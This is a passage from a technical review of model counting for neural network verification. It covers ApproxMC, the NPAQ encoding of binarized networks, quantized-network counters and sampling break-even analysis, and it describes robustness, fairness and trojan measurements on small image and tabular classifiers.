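These results apply to ApproxMC too. It makes only polynomially many SAT calls, but each call solves an instance of an NP-complete problem, and every known solver takes exponential time on some formulas. Approximate counting is still much easier than exact counting. A single exact count would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes with NP near the bottom, while approximate counting needs only a randomized algorithm and a SAT solver.

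Formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF) show that the difficulty lies in the SAT calls. These formulas join terms with "or", and each term joins variables or their negations with "and". Counting their solutions exactly is also #P-complete, but finding one solution is trivial, because satisfying any one term is enough. Adding XORs turns each term into a system of linear equations, which a computer solves quickly, so the 2016 algorithm runs in polynomial time on DNF formulas. Polynomial-time approximation for DNF goes back to Karp and Luby in the 1980s, and Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, are still working on making it faster. Unfortunately, the standard encodings of networks produce CNF rather than DNF.

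The counter doesn't need more solver calls when a neural policy's violations are rare, but in each call the solver must either find a violation in the cell or prove that none is left. How long that takes depends on the network, and there is no formula for predicting it.

### Shorter XORs and better solvers

The XORs make the solver calls harder. A random XOR over n variables includes about n/2 of them. Writing an XOR of k variables directly as clauses takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses, since each clause rules out only one combination with the wrong parity. Splitting the XOR into short pieces with helper variables avoids this exponential growth, but *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) points out that parity constraints are also fundamentally hard for resolution, the style of proof behind most SAT solvers.

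XORs alone are easy to solve. They are linear equations over 0 and 1, so Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, works well on them. CryptoMiniSat, the solver inside ApproxMC, combines Gaussian elimination with the usual clause-based search, and its developers have integrated the two more and more tightly since 2019.

Another improvement is to use fewer variables in the XORs. In Meel's example formula, x₃ is true exactly when x₁ or x₂ is true. Because x₁ and x₂ determine x₃, XORs over those two variables alone still separate all the solutions. A set of variables that determines all the others is called an independent support. It is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than the full set, and Meel reports that finding small supports automatically made counting about a hundred times faster. This method suits neural networks well because encoding a network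 adds many helper variables for its internal units, all of which are determined by the inputs.

Including each variable with a probability below one half also shortens the XORs, but it weakens the variance bound. An XOR separates two solutions that differ in a single variable only if it includes that variable, so short XORs tend to keep similar solutions together. This matters for neural networks if violating inputs form clusters. According to Meel, early analyses compensated with so many extra calls that short XORs made counters 100 to 1,000 times slower. A 2020 analysis proved a much better bound on how many solutions can lie close together, which allows XORs of roughly logarithmic length.

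Yang and Meel (2025), in *Rounding meets approximate model counting*, instead reduce the number of rounds. Their counter rounds the cell counts in a way that makes each round less likely to fail, so the median needs fewer rounds. Tan and colleagues report that, with small independent supports, this counter solves 1,787 of 1,896 benchmark formulas within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 1,211 for ApproxMC without those supports.

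ApproxMC7, introduced by Pote, Meel and Yang (2025) in *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting*, reduces the number of SAT calls the most. It checks only whether a cell contains any solution, so each cell takes one call instead of dozens. It finds the largest m for which the cell isn't empty and returns 2ᵐ times a correction factor. On a formula with about 13,000 variables, this reduced the number of calls from 336 to 17 at ε = 13. Across 2,247 formulas, ApproxMC7 solved 271 more than the previous version and ran twice as fast. An earlier counter called STAC also made one query per set of XORs, but Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, note that its error bounds had experimental support but no proof.

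The proof for ApproxMC7 takes one page but only works for ε above 1. At ε = 1, the bounds on the probabilities of overestimating and underestimating both reach one half, so taking a median doesn't help. At ε = 13, the answer is within a factor of 14 in either direction. That is too coarse to rank the ACAS Xu networks N4,9 and N5,8, whose violation rates differ almost fifteenfold, but it easily distinguishes a rate of one in a million from one in a trillion.

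Researchers also use this test inside larger algorithms. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (Li, Jiang and Xue, 2026) checks whether a formula is still satisfiable after adding l XORs, which shows roughly whether it has more than 2ˡ solutions. The paper uses this to choose which roads to strengthen and how to lay out supply chains under uncertainty. A similar method could in principle search for a policy with few violations, although the paper doesn't try this.

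### Certified counts

A wrong count is harder to notice than a wrong counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A count of 10²¹ is too large to check one input at a time, so Tan and colleagues built a version of ApproxMC whose results a separate program can verify.

They proved once, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that the algorithm meets its (ε,δ) guarantee. Each run produces a certificate, which the checker verifies using the same random bits. For every round, the certificate must show that the counter stopped at the right m. It lists at least the threshold number of solutions for the cell with m − 1 XORs, and all the solutions for the cell with m XORs. A further proof shows that the second list is complete. The checker can ignore every other cell the counter tried, so at δ = 0.2 it needs only nine completeness proofs, however many variables the formula has.

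One example is a puzzle that assigns five holes to two pigeons. Each pigeon must get at least one hole and may get several, but they can't share any. The formula has ten variables and 180 solutions, and the certified estimate is 184. On the larger benchmarks, the counter produced certificates for 1,202 formulas. The checker confirmed 1,018 of them under the same time and memory limits, and the remaining checks ran out of time or memory. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting.

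The project also uncovered several errors that developers and users had missed. CryptoMiniSat had a bug in its handling of XORs, which its routine random testing could not catch. ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds could send it into an infinite loop. One step of the published proof omitted the condition ε ≤ 1. Tan and colleagues fixed all of these, but such errors are a good reason to check counts on which a safety decision depends.

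Even with a valid certificate, a run at the default settings can be off by more than the allowed factor with a probability of up to δ, or 20%. The certificate covers only the formula, so it wouldn't catch a mistake in translating the network. In 2024, the certification method didn't yet support rounding or the search for small independent supports, the two features that speed up counting most.

### How exact and approximate counters compare

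Exact counters instead assign values to variables, which often splits the formula into pieces with no variables in common. They count the solutions to each piece separately, multiply the counts, and store each piece's count in case the same piece comes up again. This works best when the formula has a tree-like structure.

In *Model Counting in the Wild*, Shaw and Meel (2024) ran ApproxMC and five exact counters on formulas from 11 application domains. Each run had one processor core, 16 gigabytes of memory and one hour, and ApproxMC used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. The table gives the number of formulas solved in six of the domains.

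| Domain | Formulas | ApproxMC | Best exact counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux configuration | 135 | 7 | 130 |
| Industrial configuration | 128 | 4 | 126 |
| Network reliability | 256 | 145 | 174 |
| Cryptography | 411 | 389 | 181 |
| Functional synthesis | 609 | 577 | 94 |
| Binarized neural networks | 417 | 317 | 249 |

No counter is best for every formula, and approximate counters aren't always faster than exact ones. The configuration formulas have large independent supports, averaging about 750 to 800 variables, and ApproxMC can barely handle them, while exact counters solve them in seconds. The neural-network formulas, from Baluta and colleagues, have small supports of about 71 variables. But support size explains only a little of the difference, since its correlation with ApproxMC's running time across all the formulas was 0.27.

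ApproxMC's lead is smaller on neural networks than on cryptography or synthesis. The exact counter GPMC was faster on roughly the 200 easiest network formulas. ApproxMC pulled ahead only after more than a quarter of an hour, solving about 150 more between 1,000 and 3,600 seconds. The other exact counters that can handle these formulas did worse, with D4 solving 165 and Ganak none. Together, the counters solved 329 formulas, leaving 88 that none could count in an hour. Chakraborty and colleagues' 2013 advice to run an exact counter briefly and switch to ApproxMC if it doesn't finish still seems right.

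At a million evaluations per second, an hour of sampling gives the same guarantee as ApproxMC, on average, for any violation rate above about one in 600 million. When ApproxMC takes the full hour on a network formula, it is therefore faster than sampling only if violations are rarer than that.

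## How is a neural network turned into a formula whose solutions can be counted?

ApproxMC works on formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), so the network first has to be written as clauses over true/false variables. This is easiest for binarized neural networks, for which Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier). NPAQ turns each neuron into a rule about how many of its inputs are true, turns the rule into a small sorting circuit, and writes the circuit as clauses.

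### From a neuron to a rule

A binarized neuron multiplies each ±1 input by its ±1 weight, sums the products and adds a bias b. Batch normalization then subtracts μ, divides by σ, multiplies by α and adds γ, where all four are constants fixed during training. The neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three inputs, all with weight +1, and with b = −2, μ = −0.37, σ = 1, α = 0.8 and γ = 2. It outputs +1 when

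0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Three inputs of −1 or +1 can only add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the condition holds exactly when at least two of them are +1. If we write 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, the neuron becomes

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

A rule that requires at least a certain number of variables to be true is called a cardinality constraint. Removing the real-valued constants introduces no approximation, because no possible sum lies between −0.87 and 1.

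The same method works for any number of inputs n. Let T = μ − b − σγ/α. If α is positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least (n + T)/2 (rounded up) of its inputs have the same sign as their weights. For the output layer, NPAQ compares the scores of every pair of classes. Each comparison is also a cardinality constraint, and the network's answer is the class that wins all its comparisons.

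The example neuron belongs to a toy network that outputs 1 for the inputs 011, 101 and 111, and 0 for the other five. Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 0 whenever x₃ is 1. At first, 001 is the only such input for which the network outputs 0. The attacker then changes the neuron's weight for x₂ to zero, so its rule becomes x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. Now the network also outputs 0 for 011, so the attack works on two of the four inputs with x₃ = 1.

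### From a rule to clauses

Small cardinality constraints are easy to write as clauses. "At least two of three" means every pair contains a true variable, which takes three clauses. But writing "at least 50 of 100" this way would take about 10²⁹ clauses, one for every set of 51 variables. NPAQ avoids this with a sorting circuit, which moves all the 1s to the front, so the c-th output is 1 exactly when at least c inputs are 1.

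The basic part of the circuit is a comparator, which takes two bits and outputs the larger one as y₁ and the smaller one as y₂. A single comparator is enough for x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, because the rule holds when y₂ is 1. NPAQ writes this as four clauses:

- x₁ or not-y₂
- x₃ or not-y₂
- x₁ or x₃ or not-y₁
- y₂

The last clause makes y₂ true, so the first two make x₁ and x₃ true. The third clause is then satisfied whatever y₁ is. The formula therefore has two satisfying assignments, one with y₁ = 0 and one with y₁ = 1, although only one input satisfies the rule.

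This doesn't affect a yes/no verifier, because the formula still has a solution exactly when the rule does. But a counter would return twice the true number. Dividing by two doesn't fix this in general, because some inputs may leave more helper variables free than others. For example, if we replace the last clause with y₁, the formula expresses x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1. The input 11 then has two satisfying assignments, while 01 and 10 have one each, so three inputs produce a count of four.

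### Counting inputs instead of assignments

Projected counting solves this problem by counting only the distinct settings of chosen variables, here the network's inputs. ApproxMC can do this directly if its XORs and the clauses that exclude earlier solutions mention only the inputs. For the four clauses above, the projected count is one.

It gives the right number if the encoding is what Baluta and colleagues call equi-witnessable. Let φ be the original condition and ψ the formula with helper variables. The encoding must meet two requirements:

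1. For every solution of φ, some setting of the helper variables gives a solution of ψ.
2. Removing the helper variables from any solution of ψ leaves a solution of φ.

The first requirement ensures that the projected count isn't too low, and the second that it isn't too high. In a later thesis, Baluta renames such encodings "equicardinal".

Equi-witnessable encodings can also be joined by "and" as long as neither uses the other's helper variables, so NPAQ can encode each neuron separately. If an input satisfies two original conditions, each encoding has a suitable setting for its own helpers, and these settings can't conflict because the encodings share no helpers. If they did share a helper h, the count could be wrong. For example, one encoding might require h to be 1 while the other requires it to be 0, so the joined formula would have no solutions even though each encoding has one on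 its own. The 2019 paper stated the requirement about helpers incorrectly. Jiong Yang pointed out the mistake, and Baluta's thesis corrects it.

The comparator clauses above let y₂ be 1 only if both inputs are 1, but they also let it be 0 when both are 1. That is harmless if the rule must hold, because the fourth clause sets y₂ to 1. A hidden neuron's rule, however, may hold or fail, and the neuron's output has to match. With only these clauses, the formula could give a neuron the output 0 when the network gives it 1, and later layers would use that wrong value. Projected counting can't correct this, because it counts an input if any setting of the helper variables satisfies the formula. Baluta and colleagues therefore define each neuron with a double implication, which here requires the reverse clause "not-x₁ or not-x₃ or y₂". The inputs then determine the output of every neuron, although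 some wires inside the sorting circuits may still be undetermined.

*A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019) translates decision trees into CNF without helper variables. The formula for the inputs that a tree labels "true" needs only one clause for each path that leads to "false", and that clause excludes the path.

### How large the formula gets

A cardinality constraint over n variables with threshold c takes on the order of n log² c clauses and helper variables. A layer of m neurons has m such constraints, so the formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The output layer adds a term that grows with the square of the number of classes.

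For binarized networks with up to about 51,000 parameters, NPAQ produced formulas with up to 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. It took at most a minute to write each one. Other circuits could replace the sorting circuit, including one based on binary adders that needs only about n clauses per constraint. Baluta and colleagues suspect that the adder encoding is equi-witnessable too, but don't prove it.

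### Writing the specification as constraints

The specification becomes a few more clauses, joined to the network's formula by "and". Baluta and colleagues write three kinds.

For robustness, they fix an image and count the images that differ from it in at most k pixels and are classified differently. Since the original image is fixed, "at most k pixels differ" is another cardinality constraint. They shrink the MNIST digits to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, so 5,051 images, including the original, meet this constraint when k = 2.

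A trojan attack trains a network to output the class the attacker chose whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. The formula fixes each trigger pixel with a one-variable clause and requires the output to be the attacker's class. The other pixels can take any value, so the count covers all possible images with the trigger, most of which look like noise.

The fairness specification compares two people who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender. The formula therefore contains two copies of the network, which makes it about twice as long, and requires their inputs to be identical except for that feature. One version of the formula counts the pairs with the same predicted income, and two others count the pairs where the prediction differs in one direction or the other. Race has five categories in this dataset and takes three bits, so the formula has to exclude the three unused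 codes. All other combinations of features count equally, including those that no real person has.

### Quantized networks

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that binarized networks are not very common in practice. Quantized networks, which compute with low-precision numbers of perhaps 4 to 8 bits, are much more widespread. Tesla, for example, designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks.

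A quantized neuron computes a weighted sum, rounds it to the available precision, and cuts it off at zero and at some maximum. These are all operations on whole numbers with a fixed number of bits, so in principle we can write them as logic circuits and then as clauses. But the neuron now has to multiply, not just count matching signs. Multiplying an input by the weight 23 (10111 in binary) means adding four shifted copies of the input, and each addition needs its own carry bits. Baluta suggests extending NPAQ's approach to 4-bit weights in this way.

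Henzinger and colleagues prove that checking quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are much harder than those in NP. But the proof relies on numbers with exponentially many bits, so the result has little bearing on 8-bit networks, where checking a candidate violation takes only one run. To make checking more practical, they shorten the formulas by computing some values in advance and giving each variable only as many bits as it needs. This should work for counting too, because it removes only bits that never change on the inputs being considered.

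Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, avoid CNF altogether. Their tool, VerQ2, turns fixed-point arithmetic into inequalities between integers. In their experiments, numbers have eight bits, four of them after the binary point, so every value is a whole number of sixteenths. For example, 2.75 becomes 44 and 1.4375 becomes 23. Their product is 1,012, but in units of 1/256, so the network has to divide it by 16 and round, which gives 63. For any such intermediate result e, the rounded value is the integer n that satisfies

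16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8

VerQ2 combines these inequalities with symbolic execution, a method that follows every possible path through a program without fixing the inputs. The path splits into three branches at each hidden neuron, depending on whether the neuron's value is zero, the maximum, or something in between. The SMT solver Z3 discards branches that no input can reach. Since each input follows exactly one path, VerQ2 can count the inputs that follow each path and add the counts.

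A network with N neurons could require up to about 3ᴺ solver calls, although Downing and colleagues report that real cases need far fewer. At the end of each path, Z3 lists the misclassified inputs one by one. The count is exact if it finishes, and if it runs out of time, the number found so far is a guaranteed lower bound on violations. VerQ2 doesn't use hashing and gives no (ε,δ) guarantee, so it suits small input regions with few violations.

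### Full-precision networks

Most networks are trained with floating-point numbers, which store a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. Encoding a single multiplication involves multiplying the digits, adding the exponents and rounding the result, all bit by bit. *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) automates this by translating a trained network into a C program. The existing tool CBMC turns the program into CNF, and a counter then computes the projected count over the inputs.

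The method is general, but the formulas quickly become too large for their solutions to be counted. Usman and colleagues couldn't get any counts for an MNIST network, even after replacing its floating-point weights with integers. Fixing 10% of the pixels cut the number of variables by 51% and the number of clauses by 53%, but the formula was still too large. For ACAS Xu, they trained a smaller network to imitate one of the originals and analysed that instead.

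Counting floating-point inputs also changes the input distribution. Floating-point numbers are packed much more densely near zero, so fewer than 1% of the 32-bit numbers from 0 up to 1 are 0.5 or larger. A network that fails on exactly the upper half of this range has a violation rate of 50% by length but 0.8% by count, and correcting this requires weighting the inputs.

This probably affects the ACAS Xu result. Usman and colleagues find that their small network violates φ2 on 26% of the inputs that meet the precondition, while the exact rates for three of the original networks range from 0.15% to 2.20%. However, their count covers about 3.4 × 10⁹⁴ inputs, or nearly 63 bits for each of the five input variables. That is close to the full range of a 64-bit number, even though φ2 allows only a narrow range of distances and speeds. The 26% figure and the exact rates therefore seem to describe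 different input distributions as well as different networks.

### Does the formula describe the deployed network?

A count describes the deployed network only as closely as the formula matches it. The match is close for a network binarized from the start. The deployed software may use floating-point arithmetic for batch normalization, but a rounding error changes a neuron's output only if a possible sum lies extremely close to the threshold. In the example neuron, the nearest sum is 0.13 from the threshold, far more than any rounding error.

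Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, so their results may not hold for the network that actually runs. Henzinger and colleagues describe how Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for the floating-point version of a network whose idealized version had been proved robust. Quantization changes a network more than floating-point rounding does. *QEBVerif* (2022) speculates that networks become less robust as the number of bits falls. This may be true on average, but Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner show in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that there are exceptions. Either quantizing a network or adding bits can create or remove violations.

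It is therefore a mistake to binarize a full-precision network just to make its violations countable. Take a neuron with inputs of −1 or +1 that outputs 1 when 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0. Keeping only the signs of the weights gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0. The two versions agree on six of the eight inputs, but their violations can be completely different:

| The output must be 1 whenever | Violations of the original neuron | Violations of the binarized neuron |
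|---|---|---|
| x₁ = +1 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| x₂ = x₃ = +1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Retraining after binarization can make the binarized network agree with the original on more inputs. If the two disagree on a share d of the inputs that meet the precondition, their violation rates differ by at most d. With d = 1%, a count on the binarized network could still be useful if the original's violation rate is 10%. If that rate is one in a billion, d would have to be even smaller. Showing that it is would mean measuring another very rare event, on a formula that includes the full-precision network.

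## What has counting measured on real networks, and how far has it scaled?

In 2019, Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ for the first large test of counting on neural networks. They trained 84 binarized networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and turned them into 1,056 formulas. ApproxMC had 24 hours and one processor core for each formula, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. It counted 1,025 of them, or 97.1%, and nearly all of those took less than 12 hours. (In the later thesis, Baluta revised the parameter counts to between 4,692 and 53,010.)

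The networks had either one hidden layer of 100 units, two of 50 and 20, two of 100 and 50, or three of 200, 100 and 100. ApproxMC timed out 31 times, 27 of them on the largest networks and four on those with layers of 100 and 50 units. Of these timeouts, 26 were on robustness formulas and five on trojan formulas. ApproxMC finished every fairness formula.

### What NPAQ found

To measure robustness, Baluta and colleagues took 30 test digits and changed either at most two pixels or exactly three, four or five, which gave 120 formulas for each network. The table shows the average share of the changed images that each network misclassifies.

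| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 22 |

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the single-layer network has the fewest violations throughout and that the largest network has the most, but their figures support both claims only at five pixels. At five pixels, however, ApproxMC timed out on 17 of the 30 images for the largest network. That network's 38.7% average therefore covers only the 13 images that were easier to count, and isn't comparable with the other networks' averages.

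Earlier researchers had suggested that binarized networks might be more robust without adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed images to the training data. Baluta and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial training and found that the adversarially trained network had more violations than the original in 11 of 16 comparisons. The largest difference was a factor of 1.9, but at ε = 0.8, two estimates have to differ by a factor of more than 1.8², or 3.24, before their guarantees alone show which true count is larger.

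The trojan results show how much the choice of input distribution matters. The trigger leaves 96 pixels free, so the count covers 2⁹⁶ images. One single-layer network gave the attacker's class for 77.7% of real test digits with the trigger, but for only 0.19% of all possible images with it. An attacker choosing among three stages of training would pick the same stage under both measures for only 10 of 20 networks. The test-set figure is the relevant one for an attacker who stamps the trigger on real digits.

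The fairness networks predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from 66 binary features. Changing only gender, race or marital status changed the prediction for 19% of inputs on average. The direction of the change varied between networks. Changing "female" to "male" in the single-layer network raised the predicted income for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%, while in the largest network it raised it for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%. Changing "married" to "divorced" shifted predictions mostly in the same direction in all four networks, but the paper is inconsistent about which direction. The text describes a rise in predicted income, but the table shows a fall if we read its columns in the way that matches the text on gender.

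### What tighter settings cost

Baluta and colleagues repeated the counts for three fairness formulas with smaller values of ε and δ. Lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the running time from about 20 minutes to between three and nine hours. The average increase was a factor of 16, close to the factor of 18 expected from the number of SAT calls. When they also lowered δ from 0.2 to 0.01, two of the formulas took about 15 hours and the third timed out.

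The loose and tight estimates differed by about 10% at most, so the extra work barely changed the results. For the fairness table, NPAQ estimated the shares of unchanged, higher and lower predictions separately. Each set of three should add up to 100%, and the actual totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%. These checks suggest that the typical error is a few percent, far less than the guarantee allows, so the comparisons of defences are more credible than the guarantee alone would make them.

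### Did these measurements need a counter?

Baluta and colleagues prefer counting to sampling because of rare violations, yet their experiments contain almost none. They don't calculate how many draws sampling would have taken, but the 18/p rule gives the answer for the lowest nonzero rate they list in each experiment:

| Experiment | Inputs per formula | Lowest rate listed | Draws for the same guarantee |
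|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5,051 to 75 million | 10.3% (an average) | about 180 |
| Trojan attacks | 2⁹⁶ | 0.15% | 12,000 |
| Fairness | up to 2⁶⁶ | 2.07% | about 870 |

ApproxMC took hours on some of these formulas, including almost nine hours on a fairness formula. About 15,000 random samples would match its guarantee on that formula, even at the tight setting of ε = 0.1.

A single image can have a much lower violation rate than the average over 30 images, or no violations. But the robustness formulas cover so few inputs that we can run the network on all of them. Binarized networks are fast because a processor can multiply 64 pairs of one-bit values in one step, and the largest network needs only about 51,000 such multiplications. Well-written code on one machine could plausibly run ten million forward passes a second. At that speed, the 75 million images with five changed pixels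 would take under eight seconds. Computing all 960 robustness counts exactly, including those for the adversarially trained networks and the 26 that timed out, would take about 16 minutes. *NPAQ*, the tool's project page, offers the networks, test images and formulas for download, so anyone can try this.

One of the fairness results may be an exception. For the single-layer network, the share of predictions that change in one direction when marital status switches between married and divorced is reported as 0.00%. If the true share is zero, ApproxMC proved something that sampling could not, although a yes/no verifier could have proved it too. If the share is positive but rounds to zero, this is the only result in the experiments where a counter might have been the better choice.

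Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) compared sampling and ApproxMC directly in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*. They looked for small sets of input features that explain a classifier's decision, meaning that fixing those features preserves the decision for at least a share T of all settings of the other features. They report that the two methods gave similar results for T up to 97%, and that sampling was much faster. For T = 99%, they used ApproxMC on seven binarized networks that tell two digits apart. It reduced one network's explanations from 29 pixels to 10 on average, but each explanation took almost six minutes, and 11 of 100 attempts ran out of time.

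Sampling would probably have worked there too. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 random samples are enough to estimate a share to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence. Finding an explanation takes many such estimates, but at ten million forward passes a second, each one takes less than a hundredth of a second.

### Where a counter would pull ahead

The best reply on behalf of counting is that its running time barely depended on the violation rate. If that holds at much lower rates too, the counter must eventually win. The break-even rate is the one at which sampling takes exactly as long as the counter. By the 18/p rule, this is 18 divided by the number of forward passes that fit into the counter's running time. At ten million passes a second, that gives:

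| Counter's running time | Break-even violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 hour | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 24 hours | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A counter that takes a day is therefore worth using only for rates below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion. Huber's stopping rule, which needs a third as many draws, lowers that threshold to about 7 × 10⁻¹². The input space also has to be large, because a day is long enough to run the network on every possible input if it has 39 or fewer binary inputs.

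The counter's running time may not stay constant at such low rates. Baluta and colleagues grouped their formulas by rate (up to 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%) and found no strong relationship between rate and running time. But almost all the nonzero rates they list are above 0.1%, which is about eight orders of magnitude above the one-day break-even point. Each SAT call may become harder at lower rates, and we can't estimate how much harder from these experiments.

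A fair test would use networks with at least 60 binary inputs and known violation rates around 10⁻¹². One could build each by training a network normally, then adding a few units that change its output only when 40 of the input bits match a specific pattern. The true violation rate would then be about 2⁻⁴⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹³, if the network has no other violations.

### Faster counting on the same networks

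A faster counter raises the break-even rate. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) sped up counting with a solver that stores each neuron as a single rule instead of translating it into clauses. The solver tracks how many of the neuron's inputs are true and how many are undecided.

For example, a rule might make x₄ true exactly when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true. If the solver has set x₄ to false and x₃ to true, neither x₁ nor not-x₂ can be true, so the solver immediately sets x₁ to false and x₂ to true. It does this without a sorting circuit or helper variables.

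Yang and colleagues tested the new counter on the 960 robustness formulas of Baluta and colleagues. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, it produced certified counts for 86%, compared with 4% for a certified counter that uses clauses. It was also 218 times faster. The original experiment counted 934 of the 960, but without certificates and with up to 24 hours for each. Certification was useful again during development, when it exposed a bug in the solver's handling of neuron rules that ordinary testing would have had trouble finding.

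Proving that a formula has no solutions can be hard, and ApproxMC has to do it for almost every cell it lists. The network has no violations in 125 of the 960 formulas. CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, proved this for only 77 of them within 500 seconds each, while the new solver proved it for all 125. None of these formulas covers more than 75 million inputs, so running the network on every input would have been faster than either solver in the hardest cases.

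Yang and colleagues made counting much faster, but on the same small networks as in 2019. They describe earlier solver-based methods as limited to networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. PROVERO, which uses only sampling, handles networks with millions.

### Exact counts from decision diagrams

Exact counting is sometimes faster than approximate counting on these networks. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) represents a binarized network as a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one variable and leads to one of two further nodes, until the path ends at "true" or "false". Paths whose remaining tests and outcomes are identical share the rest of the graph, which keeps it small.

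For the neuron rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, the diagram only has to track the number of ones so far, so four nodes are enough. Counting starts at the bottom. When only x₃ is left and one more 1 is needed, there is one solution. When x₂ and x₃ are left, there are three solutions if x₁ = 1, because one more 1 is needed, and one solution if x₁ = 0, because two more are needed. The rule therefore has 3 + 1 = 4 solutions. Once a diagram exists, counting takes time proportional to its number of nodes.

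The hard part is combining the neurons' diagrams without the result becoming too large. For a network with 36 inputs and 25 hidden units, the diagram for the full input space had about 150 million nodes and took three hours to build. With 64 inputs and ten hidden units, BDD4BNN reached its eight-hour limit. The 36-input result is modest, because running the network on all 2³⁶ inputs at ten million a second would take less than two hours.

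BDD4BNN performs much better when only a few pixels may change. It finished every test with up to four changed pixels, on networks with as many as 784 inputs and 200 hidden units. It finished 75 of 80 tests with up to five changed pixels and 48 of 80 with up to six. On 115 tests that both tools finished, it was on average 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ, depending on the network and the number of changed pixels.

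One of the networks has 784 inputs and 180 hidden units. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways to change up to six pixels of an image, and trying them all at ten million a second would take about a year. BDD4BNN built the diagram in four minutes on average and found no violations for eight of the ten test images. A single violation would have meant a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which sampling would have needed almost two decades to estimate. This exact method gave the clearest case in these experiments of a count that sampling couldn't have provided.

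In the comparison with NPAQ, only 89 of its 115 estimates were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count. The guarantee permits this, since about 23 failures are expected at δ = 0.2. But ApproxMC's errors are usually a few percent, and for one network NPAQ's average count over ten images was less than half the exact one, so chance is probably not the explanation. Different definitions of a violation may have been used for the two tools. Zhang and colleagues count every image whose predicted class differs from the true class, and some networks misclassify several of the test digits before any pixel changes (six of the ten in one case). If NPAQ compared the new prediction with the network's original one, its counts for those digits would be very different.

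The exact results also contain errors. For one network with 150 hidden units, Zhang and colleagues list an average violation rate of 97% with up to four changed pixels. But in the same paper they report rates of at most 3% for four of the ten images at that distance, so the average can't be that high. The network has only 100 inputs, so running it on all 4.1 million changed images would give the correct rate in under a second.

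### Networks with 8-bit numbers

Downing and colleagues tested VerQ2, their exact counter for quantized networks, on medical data. In one example, two networks detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice, and two of them can vary. In the region around one patient's data, the first network misclassifies 12 of 1,089 possible inputs and the second misclassifies 273. But over 11 such regions, the second network has a lower average violation rate, 4.6% compared with 9.6%.

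Their larger experiment used 16 networks with up to 70 hidden units and let 11 of the 22 measurements change, which gives roughly three billion inputs per test. VerQ2 had 30 minutes for each of 160 tests:

| Result | Tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that there are no violations | 114 | 56 seconds |
| Exact count above zero | 5 | 74 seconds |
| Only a lower limit on the number of violations | 41 | 18 minutes |

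In one case, VerQ2 found exactly 374 violations among 2.95 billion inputs, a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. PROVERO couldn't have distinguished this rate from zero, because after 30 minutes its bounds were still about 0.2 percentage points apart in the tests that VerQ2 solved exactly. But PROVERO is designed to check whether a rate is above or below a threshold, and plain sampling would have done much better. By the 18/p rule, 142 million samples are enough to estimate this rate to within a factor of 1.8, and drawing them takes 14 seconds at ten million per second.

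Downing and colleagues also estimate that trying every input would take 22 to 25 hours per test, but this assumes only about 40,000 inputs a second. The networks have at most about 2,000 weights, so much faster code should be possible. At ten million inputs a second, trying every input would take about five minutes, the same as VerQ2's average over all 160 tests, and would always give an exact count. On the 41 tests that VerQ2 couldn't finish, PROVERO's lower limit on the violation rate was on average 5.6 percentage points higher, and therefore more informative.

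## Can weighted counting and integration handle realistic inputs?

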